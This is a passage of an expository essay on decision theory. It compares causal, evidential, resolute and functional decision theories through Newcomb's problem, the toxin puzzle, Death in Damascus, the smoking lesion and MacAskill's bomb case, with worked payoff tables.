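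Levy accepts that the plan of intending and then drinking is better than the plan of doing neither, but denies that this makes drinking rational. Gauthier judges the plan by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative plan. By the same standard, we should judge the act by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative act, and not drinking avoids a day of pain. Gauthier needs some reason to apply the comparison to whole plans but not to their parts, and Levy finds none. People who always stick to such plans may do better overall, but it doesn't follow that each of their acts along the way is rational, because a rational plan can include an irrational act.

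Levy calls this "rational irrationality". Parfit also held that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, and used an example of this against Gauthier. Suppose a man has made himself ignore threats, with good reason to believe that this would make his life go better. Someone threatens him anyway, and will kill them both if he ignores the threat. Parfit (2001) reports that Gauthier once accepted that ignoring it would be rational, but later revised his principle so that acting on a disposition is rational only while one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better.

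The revision allows the man to give in. It would also allow the committed agent in Newcomb's problem to take both boxes if she somehow learned that the predictor had mistakenly left box B empty, since she would then be worse off than if she had never committed. But she must still leave the $1,000 behind when the commitment has worked as she hoped. If she may abandon a disposition that has failed, it is hard to see why she should still act on one that has already brought her all the benefit it ever will. Gauthier has to answer that her life is still going better than if she had never acquired the disposition, a comparison Levy rejects.

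Edward McClennen, whose game between Row and Column came up earlier, defended a related view called resolute choice. A resolute chooser makes a plan and carries it out, even if she would choose differently starting afresh. McClennen contrasted her with the "sophisticated" chooser, who foresees that she will want to deviate and gives something up to prevent it, as Ulysses did.

One of McClennen's examples is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, yet prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Yudkowsky turns this into a game that has a 34% chance of continuing past noon. If it continues, a switch determines whether the player gets the certain $2,400 or the 33 in 34 gamble. Before noon, someone with these preferences would pay a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If the game continues, she would pay another penny to set it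 back. A resolute person would pay the first penny and then leave the switch on the gamble.

An agent who chooses resolutely in Newcomb's problem saves the cost of a contract. McClennen called the approach "a brief for rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability". In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) criticizes both Gauthier's and McClennen's views on the link between rationally forming an intention and rationally carrying it out.

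Everyone can agree that the ability to keep such resolutions is worth having. But Levy's objection seems sound about the final act. Even if a person profits from being resolute, it does not follow that she has a reason to drink the toxin when she could pour it away and keep the million.

### Blaming the inability to commit

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne take another approach and excuse a theory when its bad results happen only to agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham calls this the Binding Principle. It would excuse CDT for Eve's expulsion from Eden, because an Eve who could bind herself would accept a finite number of pieces of apple and stop.

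It would also excuse CDT in a case that Meacham adapts from Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus. Death has an appointment with a man in Damascus or Aleppo, and has chosen the city by a very reliable prediction of where the man will be. Under CDT, any reason the man has to think he will go to one city is therefore a reason to go to the other. Meacham puts him in the desert, an hour's walk from each city, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. He sets off for Aleppo, grows more confident that Death is there, turns back toward Damascus, and soon worries about Damascus too. He wanders unnecessarily for four hours, thirsty and tired, before heading for the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and go.

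The principle has a less welcome effect on the argument from riches. Two-boxers often answer that argument with cases in which followers of EDT end up poor. One is Newcomb's problem with two clear boxes. Another, which Meacham takes from Arntzenius, is a ten-game series in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each game.

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average per game |
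|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win or lose, but not which team will win. A causal decision theorist ignores this because nothing she has learned is causally relevant to the game. She bets on the Yankees every time and expects to finish $7 ahead.

An evidential decision theorist, by contrast, bets on the Red Sox whatever the predictor says. If she has heard that she will win, betting on the Red Sox pays $2 and betting on the Yankees pays $1. If she has heard that she will lose, betting on the Red Sox costs her $1 and betting on the Yankees costs her $2. She expects to finish $7 down, and a causal decision theorist could now ask her why *she* isn't rich. In *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, Weatherson (2024) points out that for almost any two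 theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other, and adds a case of choices over time in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing from the predictor, and would earn the same $7. Under the Binding Principle, her losses therefore don't count against EDT. But the principle doesn't excuse CDT's losses when Newcomb's predictor acted before the agent was born. So although it was meant to protect standard decision theory, the principle revives the argument from riches against CDT and removes one of CDT's best replies.

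Meacham nevertheless rejects the principle, partly by comparing it with an excuse that some defenders of CDT have offered for Death in Damascus. They say the man's trouble disappears if he can choose his city by a chance device that Death can't predict. But the device raises his chance of surviving from almost zero to 50%, so adding it creates a different problem. Adding the power to bind oneself also changes the problem. If a theory leads to disaster for people who can't bind themselves, it is no defense that they would have been all right in some other situation. Omniscience would be desirable too, but we don't excuse a theory for giving bad results to everyone who lacks it.

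Meacham does find it plausible that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result if *no* theory could avoid that result without binding. But this weaker principle doesn't help CDT or EDT in these cases, because a person could avoid the bad result without binding herself, by following a rule of doing whatever she would have bound herself to do.

Meacham counts these bad results against both theories, but allows that one of them may still be the best theory available, all things considered. It is reasonable to treat the wish to commit the same way. CDT's followers would pay to stop following it, and this counts somewhat against the theory, especially when the predictor responds only to their decisions. But EDT has the same defect in the baseball series, so the wish to commit is a poor reason for preferring EDT, and it falls well short of proving that two-boxing is a mistake.

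### Committing early and taking both boxes late

Suppose a causal decision theorist has two friends. The predictor will examine the first next week and examined the second yesterday without her knowledge. The theorist can advise the first to sign a contract and the second to take both boxes, basing each piece of advice on the effects of the act that friend is considering. Several positions in this debate allow both pieces of advice, but they differ on what the first friend will be doing when she leaves the $1,000 behind.

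| Position | Taking one box after an early commitment | Someone who never committed |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, Joyce and Burgess | She has no reason for the act itself, though committing was wise | Should take both boxes |
| Gauthier (1994) and McClennen | Rational, because it completes a plan that was worth making | Has no earlier plan to complete |
| EDT | Rational, with or without the commitment | Should take one box |
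| Yudkowsky | Rational, with or without the commitment | Should take one box |

Parfit's view about useful irrationality fits the first row. It explains how someone can be right to make herself a one-boxer and still make a mistake, by causal standards, when she takes only one box.

Gauthier and McClennen are less obvious allies for a two-boxer, since they think the committed agent acts rationally. But as Meacham notes, their proposals apply to people who have already committed themselves. The friend whose examination was yesterday has no earlier plan or disposition to stand by, so these proposals give her no reason to leave $1,000 behind. A critic who thinks she should take one box anyway has to explain why she should act as if she had made a commitment.

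## Acting as one would have committed to act

The friend whom the predictor examined yesterday has made no commitment, and it is too late for a useful one. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should still take only box B. They argue that if it is rational to commit to something, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had committed. An agent who accepts this doesn't need a contract or a new decision procedure. Whenever she faces a choice, she works out what she would have committed to doing and does it. She avoids the lawyer's fee and doesn't have to anticipate each predictor.

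The proposal has two parts, policy choice and logical dependence. Under policy choice, she picks a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and judges it by the probabilities she had before she observed anything. Under logical dependence, she treats her choice as the output of a function that the predictor's model of her also computes. Soares and Fallenstein present these as separate ideas, and a person can accept either without the other. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, combines them.

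### Newcomb's problem with two clear boxes

Policy choice makes the most obvious difference when both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor puts the million in box B if it expects the agent to take only box B after seeing the million there. If she does see it there, she should take both boxes under CDT, and also under EDT, because her choice is no longer evidence about what is in box B.

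A predictor who is right 99% of the time will usually foresee this and leave box B empty. Followers of either theory therefore average

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare this with the average for someone who has bound herself to take only box B if she sees the million in it:

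0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

The last $10 comes from the rare occasions when the predictor wrongly leaves box B empty. Her commitment doesn't cover that case, so she is free to take the $1,000. There are four policies she could follow:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only box B | Take only box B | $990,000 |
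| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only box B | $10,010 |

An agent who chooses among policies picks the one in the first row. When she sees the million, she leaves the $1,000, even though she never committed to doing so. MacDermott and colleagues point out that she does as well as someone who did commit, because the predictor foresees her choice just as reliably.

In some versions of the problem, the predictor fills box B if it expects her to take one box, without specifying what she will have seen. An agent who followed the policy in the last row would then make every prediction wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the prediction depend on her decision rule, which covers what she would do on seeing a full box, instead of on her eventual decision.

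Yudkowsky and Soares add that an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold in this problem. If she can't see into box B, she will take only that box, and the predictor will know it. They find it alarming that she expects to lose by learning something true. An agent who chooses policies doesn't need a blindfold, because she can choose a policy that ignores what she sees.

Yudkowsky and Soares also note that Parfit's stranded man faces the same problem. The ride home corresponds to the million, and paying the driver afterward corresponds to leaving the $1,000. Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains this, since cheating a driver who has saved one's life seems like a betrayal and outwitting a predictor does not. They may be right about the psychology, but someone who is sure that taking both boxes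 is rational could conclude from the comparison that the man has only a moral reason to pay.

### A separate node for the decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised* causal graphs to find out which part of the proposal is responsible for its results. In these graphs, each ordinary variable is paired with another, called its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, paths run from her decision rule to both her act and the prediction, so a vague "predisposition" is no longer needed. If the boxes are clear, another arrow runs from the prediction to the act, because she sees what the predictor did.

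A decision theory then has to specify whether the agent varies her act or her rule, and whether she takes her observations into account. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory *updateless* if she varies her rule and ignores her observations. They compare six theories on three problems, the last of which is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs with identical source code.

| Theory | What the agent does in her calculation | Newcomb's problem | Two clear boxes | Twin's dilemma |
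|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on her act and observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on her act, given her observations | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | As CDT, but with logical dependence in the graph | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on her rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on her rule | One box | One box | Defect |
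| FDT | As updateless CDT, but with logical dependence in the graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With clear boxes, all three updateless theories recommend taking one box and the others recommend taking both, so logical dependence makes no difference. An agent who varies the rule will take one box only if she also sets aside what she has seen. If she first takes into account that she has seen the million, the box is full in every scenario she compares, and the best rule is to take both.

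In the twin's dilemma, the agent has nothing to observe before choosing, so being updateless makes no difference. The recommended choice depends on whether intervening on the program's rule changes only this copy of the code, as updateless CDT assumes, or every copy, as FDT assumes.

An experiment that randomly assigns decision rules to people, much like the second of Greene's two experiments, could give an agent the information it needs to apply updateless CDT. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet describe an experiment, even in principle, that would provide the information an agent needs to apply FDT.

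### One-boxing and smoking

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate logical dependence, which they call *subjunctive* dependence, with two calculators. Suppose a working calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but both answers depend on the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are not linked in this way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris had been green.

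FDT treats the agent's decision procedure as a function and asks which output would be best. Its formula resembles CDT's:

F(a) = Σ P(o | do(f = a)) · u(o)

where f is the output of her decision function in the situation she faces. In Newcomb's problem, both her act and the prediction depend on f. Setting f to one-boxing makes box B full with probability 0.99, and setting it to two-boxing makes it full with probability 0.01. The values come out the same as EDT's, 990,000 and 11,000, but she reaches them by an intervention. One might object that an agent who is sure she follows FDT is also 99% sure that box B is full, so she might as well take the $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that to imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine her function giving a different output. The predictor's model of the function would then have given that output as well, and the box would probably be empty.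 *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a forum post, holds that anyone who assumes this dependence must accept one-boxing. That is too quick. A causal decision theorist can agree that the model and the agent compute the same function, and still deny that she should choose as though she controlled both.

In the smoking lesion problem, the agent's act depends on f, but the lesion and the cancer don't. Changing f leaves her risk of cancer alone, so FDT recommends smoking. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version, the lesion works by changing what people want. Carriers value smoking at 1,000 and others slightly dislike it, so the two groups feed different preferences into their decisions, and the agent can't tell which group she is in. If she has the lesion with probability p, then

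F(smoke) − F(refrain) = p × 1,000

because the output she is considering controls her act only if she is a carrier. At even odds, smoking is ahead by 500.

Neal thinks FDT should also recommend smoking when the lesion affects a person's decision rule instead of her desires. Other people may share her rule, but what they do doesn't matter to her. FDT therefore recommends the acts that a causal decision theorist would commit to early enough, which are taking one box and continuing to smoke.

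Neal is less convinced by what FDT adds in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor only sorts people into categories, FDT seems to recommend taking two boxes, so its followers end up as poor as CDT's. If FDT recommends one box even here, the agent has to imagine that the earlier participants whose choices the predictor studied would also have chosen differently, which Neal finds extravagant. If the predictor instead runs a conscious simulation of the agent, FDT is superfluous because CDT already recommends taking one box.

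Some cases fall between these. A programmer might prove from a program's code, without running it, that the program will take one box. The program has no reason to think it is a simulation, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. But the proof follows the program's own reasoning, so FDT recommends taking only one.

### Predictions older than the agent

Updateless CDT recommends taking only one box only if the agent's decision rule is a cause of the prediction. If the predictor worked out her whole course of reasoning before she was born, her decision rule doesn't cause the prediction, and updateless CDT recommends taking both boxes at every point in her life. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* notes the same about CDT in the case where a demon reads the agent's DNA at birth.

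Updateless CDT therefore requires specifying a date, much as son-of-CDT did, but FDT doesn't. If the predictor reasoned through the agent's decision function before she was born, her choice and the prediction still depend on the same function, and F(one-box) is still 990,000. An FDT agent in Retro Blackmail also applies the patch that a CDT agent declines. But if the demon's DNA test only picks up a trait that one-boxers tend to share, FDT recommends taking both boxes too.

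"Act as you would have committed to act" can thus mean two things. On the first reading, a person follows the commitment she would have made at some time when she could have made one. On the second, she follows the commitment she would have wanted in place before anyone predicted her choice, even if she didn't yet exist. If she could commit only after the prediction, the first reading leads to two-boxing, and only the second supports one-boxing. The usual argument for committing early gives her no reason to adopt the second reading.

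### When a function has only one output

An agent using FDT has to consider what would happen if its decision function gave an output that it doesn't give. For a fixed input, a different output is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 being something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula uses a graph of what depends on the function, and they don't know how an agent could work out that graph from observation.

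Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why the gap is serious. Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to refute it, but they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If the agent reasons this way, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing implies that box B is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. If she doesn't, she must keep the rules of arithmetic while denying one of their consequences, which makes her probabilities incoherent. Schwarz therefore doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that FDT can borrow CDT's mathematical foundations, which assume coherent probabilities.

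Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. People also have some sense of how others' predictions depend on what they decide. These examples show that useful rules of thumb exist, but they don't supply a theory. Unlike a mathematician exploring an unproved conjecture, who doesn't know that it is false, an FDT agent who has finished deliberating knows which outputs her function doesn't give.

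Schwarz asks why they need an impossible supposition. The agent could suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box in this problem, which is possible, since such people exist. That would be enough if the predictor examines the agent's own dispositions. It's less clear that it would tell her what her twin would do.

A recent blog essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, raises the question for agents who are merely similar. If a person's decision function gave a different output, would her brother's? Would a newer version of an AI model still agree with an older one? The essay considers using ordinary probabilities, so that the agent asks what else she should expect on learning her function's output. But if a lesion makes people smoke, learning that her function favors smoking is evidence that she has the lesion, and FDT would recommend not smoking.

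One could count only what the agent would learn about other *algorithms*, which would exclude the lesion. The essay's counterexample is a program that checks whether she has the lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Not smoking would then be evidence that this algorithm hasn't damaged her health, so FDT would again advise against smoking, even though the program's output doesn't depend on how she reasons.

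In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever an ordinary one shows a minus. It computes the negative of each answer if its users read the signs as others do, but the same answers in another notation if they read the signs the other way round. A reader of the blog essay replied that, on the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. That may resolve the calculator example, but it leaves open how far *similar* algorithms depend on each other.

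Another response is to give up logical dependence and keep the rest. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for agents that learn alongside one another, does this by leaving the agent uncertain about her own policy. Her beliefs about what she will do are tied to her beliefs about similar agents, so she can learn about them by conditioning on her own act. The paper describes this as a form of EDT that captures what FDT is meant to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues likewise think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only in contested cases such as the smoking lesion.

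This approach has a drawback in the smoking lesion. An agent who can't detect the lesion's influence can't use the tickle defense, so she again refrains from smoking because refraining would be good news. An agent who wants to one-box and smoke in every version of these problems still needs something like logical dependence.

Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, argues that policy choice doesn't share these problems. For a single agent in a fully described problem, the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility according to her initial probabilities. This rule is enough for a problem with two transparent boxes, as long as her policy influences the prediction in the ordinary way.

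### The bomb in the left box

MacAskill's best-known objection is to policy choice. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her $100. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if it expected her to take Right. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. It left her a note saying that it had expected her to take Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left.

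Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100 and take Right, while under FDT she should take Left. Judged by the probabilities she had before she saw the bomb, a policy of taking Left has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning her to death and otherwise costs nothing, while a policy of taking Right almost always costs $100. The policy of taking Left is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

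MacAskill thinks any decision theory should respect Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one. FDT violates this principle. Demski answers that the case relies on the predictor's error rate, so its description already includes the many other ways things could have gone. He argues that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that by this standard the policy of taking Left does best.

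MacAskill objects that this standard would have people ignore what they learn. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and finds she prefers hummus. Surely she shouldn't order avocado just because her initial probabilities favored it. Demski replies that the best initial policy is to order whichever she turns out to like. This answers the sandwich example, since policies can use information, but it doesn't help with the bomb, where the best initial policy is to disregard what one sees.

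Another reader pointed out that the case leaves open what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the real agent's response to a bomb played no part in the prediction, and FDT lets her take Right. If it saw a bomb, she can't rule out being the simulation, in which case taking Left might save the real person $100. But as in Newcomb's problem, an agent who cares only about her own fate should decide as if she were real and take Right. The reader thought people may well have such selfish values, which an updateless theory can't represent. The blog essay blocks the argument more simply by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious and the agent knows that she is.

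Demski's defense explains why someone might want to be a person who takes Left, just as Kavka's billionaire gives people a reason to want to be someone who drinks the toxin, but it doesn't explain what the woman gains by taking Left once the bomb is in front of her. Defenders of one-boxing with clear boxes can't easily dismiss the case, because they too ask an agent to give up a sure gain for the sake of situations she knows she isn't in. Gauthier's revised principle would let the woman take Right, since her disposition has clearly failed her, but would still require an agent with clear boxes to leave the $1,000 when she sees the million.

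### Whether FDT's followers do better

Schwarz calls FDT's recommendation in such cases "insane". Suppose a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never face blackmail again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the man can no longer avoid being blackmailed. A reader objected that the man may exist only as a hypothetical in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that whether he is real depends on his decision. Schwarz answered that people can be sure they are real.

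Schwarz also doesn't accept that FDT's followers simply do better. They face blackmail less often, but among people who are being blackmailed, those who pay do better. Similarly, among people who see the million, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. An engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime would consider which situations it gets into, but the best design would still depend on the environment. The engineer could also change what the agent wants, since a proud person who would rather be ruined than submit can refuse blackmail while following CDT.

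The same remedy works for twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both confess, they get five years each. If both stay silent, they get one year each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A twin who cares as much about her sister's sentence as her own never does worse by staying silent, and does better if her sister is silent too. But she would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the remedy doesn't fully replace FDT. Schwarz thinks that hardly matters, because people practically never face a predictor like the one in that problem.

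MacAskill's alternative is to apply CDT to everything, including acts, characters and rules. A disposition to keep promises may then be the best one to have even when breaking a promise is the best act. His approach preserves much of what attracts people to FDT, without its impossible suppositions. It doesn't give FDT's answer when the prediction was made before the agent existed, because no disposition she could acquire would affect it.

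Schwarz's Procreation case shows that difference without a predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose his life is worth 100 to him without children and 10 with them, and never existing is worth 0. Let k be the probability that his father's choice depended on the same function as his, and suppose that if it didn't, his father would have had children anyway. The probabilities used in FDT don't take the man's existence into account, so having children is worth 10 and not having them is worth (1 − k) × 100. If k is above 0.9, under FDT he should have children and be miserable.

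A reader replied that if every generation had reasoned this way, the first would have had no reason to start. Schwarz answered that the case requires only a probable link between the father's choice and the son's, and that he saw no sense in which followers of FDT do better. The son's life would be worth 100 if he followed CDT, and he would never have wished to commit himself to having children, because no such commitment could have influenced his father.
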